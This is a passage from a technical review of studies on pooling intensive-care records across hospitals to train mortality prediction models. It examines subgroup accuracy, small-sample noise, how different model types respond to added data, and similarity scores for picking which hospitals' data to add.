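If patients were grouped by race, however, the race in a patient's record would determine which model scores them, and that entry can change between visits. Michigan Medicine's *Same patient. Different visit. Different race and ethnicity?* reports that 39% of adults registered as "other" at one emergency visit had a different race or ethnicity on record at the next.

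The composition of the added data matters for the same reason. A sample of 1,000 patients from hospital 199 includes about 17 Black patients, and adding 1,000 patients from hospital 443 would bring in about 524 more. If illness shows up differently in Black patients' records, the pooled model would have far more examples from which to learn the difference. But hospital 443 also has its own testing and recording practices, so adding more Black patients doesn't guarantee a gain.

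### Base rates and the cut-off

An added hospital can also change a group's accuracy without changing how well the model ranks that group's patients. Adding a hospital with a high death rate tends to raise the predicted risks, and one with a low death rate tends to lower them. A logistic regression fitted without a penalty on large weights has an average predicted risk equal to the death rate in its training data. The effect on a group's accuracy depends on whether its predicted risks were too low or too high before the hospital was added.

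Suppose a model flags patients whose predicted risk of death is at least 50%. In each of two groups of 100 patients, it flags 5, of whom 4 die. Another 10 patients in each group have a predicted risk of 40%. Of these, 3 die in group A and 7 die in group B. One of the remaining 85 patients in each group also dies. Adding training data from a hospital with a higher death rate then raises the 40% predictions to 55% without changing how patients rank by risk.

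| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 8 | 12 |
| Patients flagged, before and after | 5, then 15 | 5, then 15 |
| Mean discrepancy, before and after | 3 points, then 7 | 7 points, then 3 |
| Accuracy, before and after | 95%, then 91% | 91%, then 95% |
| AUC | No change | No change |

If 90% of the test patients belong to group A, overall accuracy falls from 94.6% to 91.4% while group B gains four points.

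Flagging a patient as likely to die raises expected accuracy only if that patient's real risk of death is above 50%, which is true of few people in intensive care. So adding data from a hospital with a low death rate can raise a group's accuracy just by making the model flag fewer patients, but the model then misses more deaths.

Tan and colleagues use mean discrepancy to track these movements. It limits how accurate a model can be. In a group of n patients, let F be the number of false alarms and M the number of missed deaths. The model flags F − M more patients than die, so

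mean discrepancy = |F − M| / n

1 − accuracy = (F + M) / n.

Because |F − M| cannot exceed F + M, mean discrepancy cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. In the earlier example of a group of 50 with 4 deaths and 7 flagged patients, accuracy is therefore at most 94%. The model reaches 94% only if it flagged all four patients who died. If it flagged none of them, it made 11 errors and its accuracy is 78%.

Across the ICU experiments, Tan and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between mean discrepancy and accuracy in every subgroup. The changes in the two measures after adding a hospital were also negatively correlated, at least in the minority groups. The researchers conclude that mean discrepancy is a key factor in whether adding a hospital helps a group.

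Part of this correlation is arithmetic. When a model flags very few patients, nearly all its errors are missed deaths, so F is close to zero and the two quantities above are almost equal. Any change in missed deaths then moves both together. A low discrepancy also doesn't mean the predictions are good. In the group of 50, flagging nobody gives a discrepancy of 8 points and an accuracy of 92%, while flagging four patients who all survive reduces the discrepancy to zero but lowers accuracy to 84%.

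### How many patients lie behind these results?

The test sets often contain very few patients from minority groups. When two models classify the same patients, each prediction that flips goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a share q of n predictions flips, with gains and losses about equally likely, the standard error of the change in accuracy is √(q/n). The table assumes that 10% of predictions flip and that each group has its usual share of a 400-patient test set.

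| Group | Patients at the hospital | Expected in the test set | Effect of one patient on accuracy | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, hospital 338 | 41 | 6 | 17 points | 13 points |
| Black, hospital 199 | 42 | 7 | 15 points | 12 points |
| Black, hospital 420 | 157 | 18 | 5 points | 7 points |
| "Other", hospital 458 | 132 | 21 | 5 points | 7 points |
| Black, hospital 167 | 154 | 29 | 3 points | 6 points |
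| Black, hospital 458 | 747 | 122 | 0.8 points | 3 points |
| White, hospital 199 | 2,434 | 385 | 0.3 points | 1.6 points |

In the hospital 199 example, the 15-point gain for Black patients is one more correct prediction, and the one-point loss for White patients is about four more wrong predictions.

Repeating the experiment with new splits is of limited help because hospital 199 has only 42 Black patients. Even a test on all 42 would have a standard error of about 5 points. The large gains with the LSTM at hospitals 199 and 338 may be real, but each is based on about 40 people.

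The AUC for Black patients at hospital 167 is no more reliable. A test set would include about 29 of them, and at a death rate of 7%, about two would die and 27 would survive. With an AUC of 0.80, the standard error of a single measurement would be about 0.19. If the model ranked one of the two patients who died below five more survivors, the AUC would fall by 0.09.

The gain in overall AUC at that hospital was not entirely repeatable either. When Shen and colleagues added data from one hospital at a time to 1,500 of its records, the AUC of their logistic regression rose in eight cases and fell in three, with changes from −0.012 to +0.019.

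Chance could explain why a group loses with every addition, as Black patients did at hospital 167, because all the comparisons at one hospital share the same starting model. Suppose that model happens to get 20 of 21 "Other" patients right at hospital 458, when 18 or 19 would be typical. Nearly every pooled model will then look worse, and the 11 declines will mostly reflect that one lucky result. The declines at hospital 420 after adding its own records also suggest noise, since those records bring no distribution shift, though a simple model that settles on the majority's pattern as its data grow could also cause them.

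Tan and colleagues also average the results over the target hospitals. For Black patients, the best added hospital raised accuracy by 4.2 points, the median one raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. For White patients, the changes were +2.3, +0.7 and −3.4. The best of 11 random changes is typically 1.6 standard deviations above their mean, and the worst is typically as far below it, so a random error of 2.6 points per comparison would produce a best case of about +4.2 and a worst case of about −4.2 even if the added hospitals did not really differ. By the formula above, the standard error for Black patients in a single test set is larger than 2.6 points at 11 of the 12 hospitals.

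### Worst-group accuracy

Small samples are an even bigger problem for worst-group accuracy. Shen and colleagues got opposite results for hospitals 443 and 199 when they added data from the three most similar hospitals.

| | Worst-group accuracy | Disparity | Best-group accuracy (the sum of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 443, own records | 0.583 | 0.329 | 0.912 |
| With three similar hospitals | 0.833 | 0.050 | 0.883 |
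| Hospital 199, own records | 0.750 | 0.198 | 0.948 |
| With three similar hospitals | 0.500 | 0.448 | 0.948 |

At hospital 199, the same addition slightly raised the overall AUC. The best group's accuracy did not change, so disparity rose only because the worst group's accuracy fell.

Shen and colleagues attribute the loss at hospital 199 to small samples, and the gain at hospital 443 may also be due to small samples. The drop from 0.750 to 0.500 at hospital 199 is what a group of four would show if the number of patients classified correctly fell from three to two. The rise from 0.583 to 0.833 at hospital 443 matches an increase from 7 to 10 patients out of 12, and that hospital would have about 13 "Other" patients in a test set.

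The results for adding single hospitals are just as erratic. At hospital 199, ten of the 11 changes in worst-group accuracy are zero, ±0.25 or ±0.75. At hospital 338, four additions left worst-group accuracy unchanged and the other seven raised it by 0.50 to 0.75. At hospital 73, all 11 additions lowered it, one of them by 0.92. Hospital 199 has three Asian patients in total and hospital 338 has five, so a test set may contain only one Asian patient, and accuracy for that group is then either 0% or 100%.

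Worst-group accuracy is also biased downwards, because it is the lowest of the groups' accuracies and a small group can score low by chance. Suppose a model is truly 92% accurate for every group, and a test set at hospital 199 has 7 Black and 8 "Other" patients. The chance that the model gets all 15 right is 0.92¹⁵, or 29%. In the other 71% of test sets, the model misclassifies at least one of these patients, so worst-group accuracy is 87.5% or lower even though the model's true accuracy is the same for every group.

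### The MIMIC-IV results under corrected headings

The column headings in Tan and colleagues' main table of MIMIC-IV results are in the wrong order. They are printed as Asian, Black, Hispanic, Other, White and Overall, but the figures fit the order Overall, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Other and White.

We can check this with the weighted-average formula, using the size of each group within each type of admission. The table below compares the average of the five group changes with the overall change, in percentage points, under both readings.

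| Target and added admissions | As printed: weighted average, stated overall | Corrected: weighted average, stated overall |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, more emergency | +0.73, +0.1 | +0.19, +0.2 |
| Emergency, elective | +0.07, −0.1 | −0.08, −0.1 |
| Urgent, elective | +0.59, +0.9 | +0.71, +0.7 |
| Urgent, emergency | +0.99, −0.1 | +0.54, +0.5 |

All nine rows of the original table agree to within rounding under the corrected headings, but only three do under the printed ones. Two other tables in the paper confirm the correction, because they list the same 45 group changes under the group names that the corrected order implies. One of these tables is supposed to describe a different experiment, in which only one group's records were added, yet its accuracy changes are identical. It probably repeats the figures by mistake, so it is not independent evidence about that experiment.

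The corrected changes in accuracy, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Target | Added | Overall | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elective | Elective | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Elective | Emergency | +0.1 | −0.1 | +1.0 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Elective | Urgent | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Emergency | Elective | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
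| Emergency | Emergency | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | +2.0 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Emergency | Urgent | −0.1 | −2.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Urgent | Elective | +0.7 | −0.1 | −1.1 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Urgent | Emergency | +0.5 | −4.2 | −1.8 | +0.7 | +1.6 | −0.1 |
| Urgent | Urgent | +0.2 | −1.2 | +1.8 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

The correction changes which groups gain and which lose. The paper's text follows the printed headings, so it reports losses of 0.1 points for Black patients and 1.1 for Hispanic patients when elective admissions are added to urgent ones. In fact, Asian patients lost 0.1 points, Black patients lost 1.1 and Hispanic patients gained 0.7.

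Adding elective admissions to emergency admissions lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points but raised accuracy for Hispanic patients by 1.0. However, MIMIC-IV has only 741 Hispanic emergency admissions. Even if the test had covered all of them, the standard error would be about 1.2 points if 10% of predictions flipped, which is more than the gain itself. The largest change in the table, −4.2 points for Asian patients, comes from a category of admissions with only 12 Asian patients.

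### Evidence from larger data sets

Data sets outside medicine give a better idea of how large the real effects are. When Shen and colleagues added Californians to a South Dakotan training set in the census experiment, the worst-off racial group lost about as much accuracy as everyone else.

| Model | Change in overall accuracy | Change in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −2.5 points | −3.5 points |
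| Gradient boosting | −2.6 points | −2.3 points |
| Nearest neighbours | −3.5 points | −2.3 points |
| Neural network | −2.7 points | −2.7 points |

The gap between the best and worst groups did not change significantly, though Shen and colleagues note that the size of those groups in the test set varied a lot. When they instead added training data while keeping the mixture of the two states fixed, worst-group accuracy rose for every model. The groups in this experiment mostly gained or lost together.

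Rolf and colleagues did find a group that did worse when data from another group were added, in data sets large enough to rule out most of the noise. They trained a linear model to predict from the text of a book review whether the reader gave five stars. They used 400,000 training reviews, half of history and biography books and half of fantasy and paranormal ones. They kept the number of reviews from one genre fixed, added reviews from the other, and measured the model's AUC within the first genre.

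Adding reviews from the other genre lowered the AUC only when the training set already held many reviews from the genre under test, and the drop was small. For some starting sizes, the AUC was highest with a moderate number of outside reviews. Londschien and colleagues found the same pattern in intensive care. Base rates can't explain the drop, because the AUC within a genre depends only on how the model ranks the reviews, and the two genres had nearly equal shares of five-star reviews (39% and 41%).

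A more flexible model does not always reduce the harm from added data, even though it could learn a separate pattern for each group. Rolf and colleagues tested this on 405,130 online comments, using small pre-trained language models of several sizes to detect toxic ones. They began with all the comments about one group (women, men, Christians or Muslims) and added comments from the rest of the data. The larger models generally had higher AUCs, but extra layers sometimes increased the harm from the added comments. Part of this may be because all the models used the same learning rate and length of training, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

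## Do logistic regression, boosted trees and recurrent networks react differently?

Rolf and colleagues tested only larger and smaller versions of one model design on toxic comments. Logistic regression, boosted trees and LSTMs learn in quite different ways, so adding another hospital's records could help one of them and harm another.

### What each model can do with a second hospital's records

A logistic regression calculates

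log odds of death = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where each x is one of the patient's features and each w is its weight. The weights are the same for every patient, so if a feature is a stronger warning sign at one hospital than at another, the pooled model has to use a compromise.

Suppose each extra unit of lactate adds 0.5 to the log odds of death at the target hospital and 0.1 at an added hospital of the same size. If lactate varies equally at both, its weight in a pooled logistic regression will be about 0.3. For a target-hospital patient whose lactate is 4 units above average and whose log odds would otherwise be −3, the true risk is 27%, but the pooled model predicts 14%. To fix this, the developer would have to add a second lactate feature that is set to zero at the added hospital. A feature that only identifies the hospital would not be enough, because it would shift the log odds of all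 that hospital's patients by the same amount.

Boosted trees can make this distinction without help. A decision tree sorts patients with yes-or-no questions, such as whether lactate is above 4, and gives the same output to everyone in the same group. If one blood test is missing for nearly all patients at the added hospital, a tree can split on whether the test is missing and then use a different lactate cut-off on each side. But below such a split, the tree learns each hospital's pattern almost entirely from that hospital's own records, so the added data barely help. Because a boosted model has many trees, it can split some of them by hospital and fit the rest to all patients. This is a plausible advantage, but neither central study examined which splits its trees made.

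Trees and linear models also differ on values outside the training range. Londschien and colleagues point out that trees predict a constant there, while a linear model's predictions keep rising or falling. Suppose a model trained on creatinine in US units receives a normal value in European units, 88. If the logistic regression's weight is 0.2 per unit, this value adds more than 17 to the log odds, and the model predicts almost certain death. A tree would treat the patient like those with the highest creatinine in its training data, which is also wrong but much less extreme. Londschien and colleagues regard predicting a constant as a conservative way to handle distribution shift, though they did not test its effect separately.

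An LSTM updates its running summary of a patient's measurements, called the cell state, at every step:

new state = f × old state + i × new information.

The network calculates f and i, both between 0 and 1, from the current measurements and its own previous output. If f is 0.98 every hour, 62% of what the network stored at the start remains after 24 hours, compared with 8% if f is 0.9.

An LSTM processes measurements in sequence, so it can learn how often a hospital records them. Suppose nurses record blood pressure every hour at the target hospital and every four hours at the added one, and the software repeats the last value in between. Four identical hourly values would suggest an unusually stable patient at the target hospital, but at the added one they could be a single measurement repeated. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that LSTMs suffer from added data because they rely more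 on patterns over time, but they did not test this explanation.

The size of LSTMs is also a reason to expect them to benefit more from added data. With 52 features and 64 hidden units, an LSTM has 4 × 64 × (64 + 52 + 1) = 29,952 weights, compared with 53 for a logistic regression. Developers limit how closely such a network can fit its training data, but it probably still needs more patients to learn a reliable pattern.

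### How the records reach each model

A comparison of models also depends on how researchers prepare the data. Logistic regression and boosted trees take one row of numbers per patient, so they must reduce a day of measurements to a fixed set of features before training these models. For each continuous measurement, Londschien and colleagues calculate ten features, including the last value, the mean, the minimum, the maximum, the slope over time and the share of hours with a reading.

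These summaries can determine which type of model performs better. Burger and colleagues trained boosted trees with and without them, and compared both versions with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network slightly simpler than the LSTM. They used four outcomes in each of the five largest databases, for 20 comparisons. When the trees received only the last value of each measurement, the GRU had the higher AUC in 13 of the 20. When the trees also received summaries, the GRU had the higher AUC in only two.

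Shen and colleagues gave all three models the same features and did not add summaries for logistic regression or boosted trees. This may have given their LSTM an advantage that it would not have in a hospital where developers prepare summaries.

The models also handle missing values differently. LightGBM accepts blanks and learns which side of each split to send them to, while a logistic regression or an LSTM needs a number for every input. Both central studies chose their models from *Yet Another ICU Benchmark*, whose software can fill in missing values and add features that mark where they were. Shen and colleagues did not fill in missing values, but they do not specify what number the logistic regression and the LSTM received instead. If it was zero after the usual scaling, an untested patient had the same input as one with an average result. The trees could then use missing tests to recognise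 a hospital, but the other two models could do so only if they also received the missing-value markers.

### Do the models gain and lose at the same hospitals?

In the direct-transfer experiments of Shen and colleagues, the changes in AUC for boosted trees correlated more strongly with those for logistic regression (0.76) than with those for the LSTM (0.47). Squaring these correlations gives a shared variation of 58% for trees and logistic regression and 22% for trees and the LSTM.

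The true agreement could be higher or lower. The published p-values are consistent with a calculation over 144 pairs of hospitals, but only 132 pairs contain two different hospitals. The extra 12 are probably cases where the model was trained and tested at the same hospital, so the change is zero by definition. If the average loss in the other pairs is about as large as its standard deviation, excluding those 12 would lower the correlations to about 0.74 and 0.43.

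Chance, by contrast, lowers the measured correlation between the LSTM's results and the trees' results. An LSTM starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same patients gives two different models. If chance caused half of the variation in the LSTM's results and a fifth of the variation in the trees', a true correlation of 0.74 would appear as 0.47.

Two models' losses can be perfectly correlated and still differ in size. In the census experiment by Shen and colleagues, which added other states' data to South Dakota's, much the same states did the most harm to every type of model. But XGBoost's losses were about a tenth as large as the other models', and it lost no significant accuracy from adding California's data. Boosting alone can't explain this, because the other version of boosted trees in the experiment lost as much as logistic regression. The cause may be a setting such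 as the depth of the trees.

### The conflicting results for LSTMs

Shen and colleagues found that adding even the three least similar hospitals (73, 252 and 338) slightly improved the LSTM's AUC at hospital 443. They link this to the common belief that deep learning benefits more from extra data. By contrast, Tan and colleagues found that adding any other hospital generally harmed the LSTM's overall accuracy, and harmed it more than that of the other two models.

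The two findings conflict at hospital 443. Tan and colleagues report that after data was added, the LSTM's results there improved for "Other" patients but changed little or got worse for every remaining group. A test set would include only about 13 "Other" patients.

| | Shen and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure for the LSTM | AUC | Accuracy |
| Local training records | 1,500 | 1,000 |
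| Added records | 4,500 from three hospitals | 1,000 from one hospital |
| LSTM settings | Tuned, with a smaller hidden layer than for the full data set | No tuning described |
| Target hospitals shown | 443 | All 12 |

The number of added records is an unlikely explanation. The earlier formula for linear regression gives a break-even gap between two hospitals' true risks of 8.8 percentage points in the design of Tan and colleagues and 5.9 in that of Shen and colleagues, so the larger addition, by Shen and colleagues, should have been riskier. However, three hospitals may differ from the target in different directions, so their differences may partly cancel out, and the formula may not apply well to an LSTM.

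Shen and colleagues also added single hospitals to the LSTM's training data, 1,500 records at a time, which is much closer to what Tan and colleagues did. The AUC rose for some pairs of hospitals and fell for others. So the two studies' results still differ when the added data are similar.

The choice of measure could explain the disagreement, because a model can get better at ranking patients and still lose accuracy by flagging more of them. An LSTM trained on 1,000 local records, with perhaps 60 deaths among them, may never predict a risk high enough to flag anyone. After training on another 1,000 records, it might start to flag patients, with more false alarms than correctly predicted deaths. Tan and colleagues report their LSTM results only as accuracy, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

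Poor tuning could also shift the effect of adding data in either direction. A network with too many weights for 1,000 patients can fit their quirks instead of general patterns, and its results can vary a lot from one run to the next. But an oversized network should gain more from extra data.

The improvement at hospital 443 is also not strong evidence by itself, because it is small and comes from one hospital with few deaths in its test set. Tan and colleagues cover all 12 hospitals, which makes their pattern harder to attribute to chance, but each hospital's comparisons share one starting model. Without the AUC of their LSTM or the accuracy of Shen and colleagues' LSTM, we can't tell whether extra records made the network worse at recognising patients at risk.

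### Pooling whole databases

Burger and colleagues made a much larger comparison, covering seven types of model in seven databases. They tuned the settings of every type and averaged results over three random starts for the trees and networks. The table shows the change in AUC, averaged over four outcomes, when they trained on all the databases instead of only the one used for testing. The xLSTM is a 2024 extension of the LSTM.

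| Tested on | Logistic regression, last values | Boosted trees, last values | Boosted trees, summaries | GRU | xLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | −0.015 | −0.006 | −0.012 | −0.010 | −0.004 |
| MIMIC-IV | −0.017 | −0.007 | −0.009 | −0.004 | −0.002 |
| HiRID (Switzerland) | −0.003 | +0.004 | +0.004 | +0.005 | +0.006 |
| Amsterdam | −0.004 | +0.002 | 0.000 | +0.004 | +0.006 |
| Salzburg | not usable | +0.004 | +0.009 | +0.006 | +0.012 |
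| Chinese children's hospital | −0.105 | −0.045 | −0.033 | −0.017 | −0.024 |

Three of the four pooled figures for logistic regression in Salzburg are identical to those for Amsterdam, probably because of a copying error, so the table leaves them out.

Logistic regression fared worst. In all 16 comparisons across eICU, MIMIC-IV, HiRID and Amsterdam, pooling was less favourable for logistic regression than for boosted trees with the same inputs. We would expect this if a single set of weights has to suit every hospital. The loss was largest at the children's hospital, where one weight for creatinine has to suit both infants and adults. The comparison doesn't prove that sharing weights is the cause, because trees and logistic regression differ in other ways too, but it comes closer to a test than anything in the two central studies.

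The recurrent networks responded best to pooling. In the five largest databases, the xLSTM gained more or lost less than the trees with summaries in 17 of 20 comparisons. Tan and colleagues found the opposite for their LSTM. But most of these differences are only around 0.01, and the databases have tens of thousands of stays, which give a network much more to learn from than 1,000 local records.

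A model that loses little accuracy from pooling is not necessarily the best one to use. After pooling, the trees with summaries still had a higher AUC than every neural network in 19 of the 20 comparisons. For decompensation in eICU, for example, pooling cut their AUC lead over the xLSTM from 0.023 to 0.008.

In both American databases, the trees with summaries also lost more than the trees with last values. The summaries include how often staff took each measurement, which varies between hospitals, so the trees may learn more local habits from them. Burger and colleagues did not test this explanation.

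### Moving a network to an unseen hospital

Islam, Hanif and Kim (2026), in *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, compared five ways of forecasting a patient's vital signs one hour ahead. ARIMA is a classical method that predicts each measurement from its own past, and vector autoregression (VAR) is a linear method that uses all the measurements together. For each of ten eICU hospitals, the researchers trained the models on the other hospitals and tested them on that one.

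| Model | Error on the standard test | Error at unseen hospitals | Increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.279 | 0.301 | 0.022 | 7.9% |
| VAR | 0.241 | 0.263 | 0.022 | 9.1% |
| Feedforward neural network | 0.196 | 0.214 | 0.018 | 9.2% |
| GRU | 0.107 | 0.119 | 0.012 | 11.2% |
| LSTM | 0.094 | 0.106 | 0.012 | 12.8% |

The error is the root-mean-square error after scaling each vital sign to a range from 0 to 1. The LSTM's error rose by only about half as much as ARIMA's in absolute terms, but by a larger percentage because it started from a much lower error. Islam and colleagues conclude that the LSTM is more sensitive to differences between hospitals, though it remained the most accurate model at unseen hospitals.

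The gap between 12.8% and 7.9% could also be due to chance. The standard deviation of results across the ten hospitals was 0.011 for the LSTM and 0.028 for ARIMA. If the two sets of errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 5 percentage points, roughly the size of the gap.

The standard test is also an unusually easy baseline because it uses the last 15% of each patient's stay, and the models trained on the first 70% of the same stays. The increase at unseen hospitals therefore reflects both new patients and new hospitals. The study also doesn't include logistic regression or boosted trees, and predicting the next hour's heart rate is very different from predicting death.

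Tranchellini and colleagues compared three neural networks for predicting sepsis. A convolutional neural network (CNN) detects short patterns by sliding a small window along the measurements, and InceptionTime combines windows of several lengths. The table shows their results, averaged over four direct transfers between the Swiss database and the two American ones.

| Network | AUC after transfer | AUC of a local model | Loss |
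|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.660 | 0.737 | 0.077 |
| LSTM | 0.640 | 0.719 | 0.080 |
| InceptionTime | 0.633 | 0.748 | 0.115 |

The CNN had the highest AUC in three of the four transfers, and Tranchellini and colleagues found its results slightly less variable than the LSTM's across their wider set of training methods. They suggest that a design that works at many hospitals can be preferable to one that is slightly better at a single hospital. The table supports this for InceptionTime, which had the best local results of the networks but lost the most in transfer. Bohlen and colleagues also found that simpler models lost less in transfer. But the CNN and the LSTM lost almost the same amount, so most of the CNN's lead over the LSTM was already there before transfer.

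With only 5% of the local training data (fewer than 1,500 stays in the Swiss database), the LSTM had a higher AUC than the CNN and InceptionTime in all three databases. In the Swiss database, its AUC was 0.650 and the CNN's was 0.567.

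## Can one tell in advance which hospital's records to add?

Each of the 12 eICU hospitals could add records from any of the other 11, which makes 2,047 possible combinations. Shen and colleagues trained 25 models for each experiment, so trying every combination would take about 51,000 models for one target hospital. There are 165 ways to add three hospitals, but Tan and colleagues set up the choice one hospital at a time, picking the best one to add at each step, which takes 30 trials to reach three.

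A hospital can't try training on records it doesn't have. This is a bigger problem than computing time, since a logistic regression on a few thousand records takes seconds. Shen and colleagues note that hospitals share data only after years of planning, and an owner may want payment before releasing anything. A hospital therefore needs to rank candidate hospitals from limited information.

Common sense can rule out some hospitals' records. Londschien and colleagues left the children's hospital and the infection-only database out of most of their training sets, reasoning that someone building a model for general adult intensive care would do the same. None of the 12 eICU hospitals is such an obvious exclusion.

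### The similarity score

What the target hospital wants to know is how much its AUC will change when it adds a candidate's records. Shen and colleagues replace this with an easier question, how well a model trained only at the candidate works at the target. They then look for a distance between the two hospitals' records that predicts the answer without training a mortality model at all. Their preferred distance takes four steps:

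1. Label each record from the candidate hospital 1 and each record from the target hospital 0.
2. Fit a logistic regression that estimates, from a record's contents, the probability that it came from the candidate.
3. Limit the estimates to between 0.01 and 0.99, for numerical stability.
4. Average the estimates over the candidate's records.

The score is about 0.5 if the two sets of records are alike, because the classifier can only guess, and close to 1 if they are very different.

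Suppose the hospitals differ only in how often a lactate result is missing, 60% of the time at the candidate and 10% at the target. With equal samples, the probability that a record came from the candidate is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86 if lactate is missing and 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9) = 0.31 if it is present. The score is the average of these probabilities over the candidate's records, 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.31, or about 0.64.

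The same classifier can also be used to estimate the KL divergence. If s is its output for a record, then s / (1 − s) estimates how many times more common such a record is at the candidate than at the target. Here the ratios are 6 and 0.44. The KL divergence is the average of their logarithms over the candidate's records, 0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln 0.44, or about 0.75. Shen and colleagues used this method because intensive-care records have too many dimensions to estimate the two distributions directly. In the eICU data, 40 principal components (combinations of features that capture as much variation as possible) are needed to account for 95% of the variance.

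They calculated both measures from the features alone and from the features together with the outcome. Including the outcome should help detect concept shift, but a logistic classifier mostly can't do that. It adds up a contribution from each feature and one from the outcome, so it can't represent a feature that is linked to higher risk at one hospital and lower risk at the other. This may be why the two versions of the score gave almost identical results.

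### How well the score predicts losses

Shen and colleagues compared each measure with the change in AUC under direct transfer across all pairs of hospitals. They also tested simpler measures based on differences in patients' age, sex and race and in the death rates of those groups.

| Measure of difference | p-value of its correlation with the AUC change |
|---|---|
| Similarity score | 0.0005 |
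| KL divergence | 0.03 |
| Mix of patients by race | 0.05 |
| Mix of patients by sex | 0.06 |
| Mix of patients by age | 0.08 |
| All three mixes together | 0.43 |
| Death rates by age, sex or race | 0.84 to 0.90 |

The score had the strongest correlation, −0.30, so adding data from less similar hospitals tended to produce worse models for the target. The score therefore accounts for about 9% of the variation in AUC changes. The p-values for the KL divergence imply a correlation of about −0.19, or 4% of the variation, which is hardly different from the result for race. The p-values are also too small, because they treat the 132 pairs as independent although each hospital appears in 22 of them.

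One reason for the weak link is that the score barely depends on which hospital supplies the training data and which one uses the model. When both hospitals supply the same number of records, an ordinary logistic classifier gives the same average whichever hospital is labelled 1, apart from the small effect of limiting the estimates. Transfer, however, is far from symmetric. In the grid of results published by Shen and colleagues, a logistic regression trained at hospital 73 had an AUC 0.23 lower at hospital 458 than the local model, while one trained at 458 had an AUC 0.02 higher at 73 than the local model there. All 11 outside models beat the local model at hospital 73, and all 11 did worse than the local model at 458. Such differences depend on the quality of each hospital's own data, which a similarity score does not measure.

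The score probably has an even weaker correlation with the gain from adding a hospital's records. AUC changes under direct transfer correlated at 0.47 with the changes from adding the same hospital's records. If the score is related to the gain only through the changes under direct transfer, their correlation is about 0.30 × 0.47 = 0.14, so the score would explain about 2% of the variation in the gain.

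A related measure did better on the census data. Shen and colleagues calculated how much adding a state's records increased the training set's KL divergence from the South Dakotan test data, and called the increase the excess KL. Adding states with a higher excess KL lowered accuracy more, for all five types of model. Shen and colleagues suggest treating an excess above zero as a warning that the added data will not help. This would be too cautious as a strict rule. Almost any outside source increases the divergence, but in the eICU experiments, adding a single hospital raised the AUC of the logistic regression in 105 of 132 cases and lowered it in 23.

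### Adding the three most or least similar hospitals

Shen and colleagues used the score to choose hospitals for the hospital 199 experiment, in which adding the three most similar hospitals raised AUC and adding the three least similar lowered it. (The paper attributes both results to the "worst three", but the surrounding text shows that the first should read "best three".) Adding the most similar hospitals also gave better results than adding the least similar ones at hospital 443, including when each hospital supplied only 1,200 or 1,000 records.

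The grid of single additions gives a less favourable picture of the choices at hospital 199.

| Added hospital | Similarity to 199 | AUC change under direct transfer | AUC change when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Among the three most similar | 0.00 | +0.011 |
| 458 | Among the three most similar | −0.02 | +0.010 |
| 167 | Among the three most similar | −0.13 | −0.023 |
| 73 | Among the three least similar | −0.15 | +0.007 |
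| 252 | Among the three least similar | −0.14 | −0.007 |
| 443 | Among the three least similar | −0.01 | +0.020 |

Of the 11 candidates, hospital 443 gave the largest gain and hospital 167 the largest loss, the reverse of what the score predicted. Added one at a time, the three "similar" hospitals changed the AUC by an average of −0.001 and the three "dissimilar" ones by +0.007. But when each group of three was added together, the AUC was 0.029 higher with the similar group. Each of these numbers has a standard error of perhaps 0.013 to 0.03, so chance could explain either result.

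At hospital 443, the results of adding one hospital at a time match the score better. Adding one of the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC by an average of 0.019, compared with 0.010 for the three least similar. But hospital 188, the only one whose records lowered the AUC, was not among the three least similar.

The score picked the same three hospitals (300, 458 and 167) for both targets, although 53% of patients are Black at hospital 443 and only 2% at hospital 199. It may partly identify hospitals with typical records, which would be useful to many targets, more than hospitals that match a particular target. Consistent with this, hospital 300 had the highest average gain of any added hospital, 0.023.

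The score's main advantage is that it needs little data. Scores calculated from 100 records correlated at 0.972 with those from 2,000, and scores from 50 records at 0.955. A hospital could ask each candidate for a small sample before negotiating for the rest. But these correlations mean only that a small sample gives nearly the same ranking as a large one, not that the ranking is a better guide to how the records will affect the model.

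### Testing the candidate's model

A target hospital can use direct transfer to choose whose records to add. Each candidate hospital trains a model on its own patients and sends it over, and the target hospital tests the model on its own patients. Sending a model may be easier to arrange than sending records. The 0.47 correlation suggests that the transfer test is more informative than the similarity score.

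The published grids allow a rough check. If each of the 12 target hospitals had added the one candidate whose logistic regression transferred best (averaging where candidates tie), the average gain in AUC would have been 0.024, compared with 0.015 for a candidate picked at random and 0.036 for the best candidate in hindsight. These figures overstate how well the method works, because both grids use the same test patients, and a candidate whose model happens to suit those patients will tend to score well in both.

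The software library *dashi* has separate tools for measuring distances between hospitals' data and for training a model at each hospital and testing it at the rest. Users can therefore check whether a difference in the data actually harms predictions. Burger and colleagues consider it unrealistic in deployment to choose the source database whose model transfers best, because this requires patients with known outcomes to test on. They consider training on all the other databases more realistic for a hospital with little data. A hospital with 1,500 records does have some patients to test on, though few of them will have died.

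### Forecasts from summary statistics

A hospital that can't obtain even a sample or a model may still be able to get averages. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, propose a "data usefulness coefficient", ρ², that uses only the average of each feature and no outcomes. It forecasts the fall in excess error, the error beyond what the best model of that type would make:

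excess error after adding ÷ excess error before = 1 − ρ².

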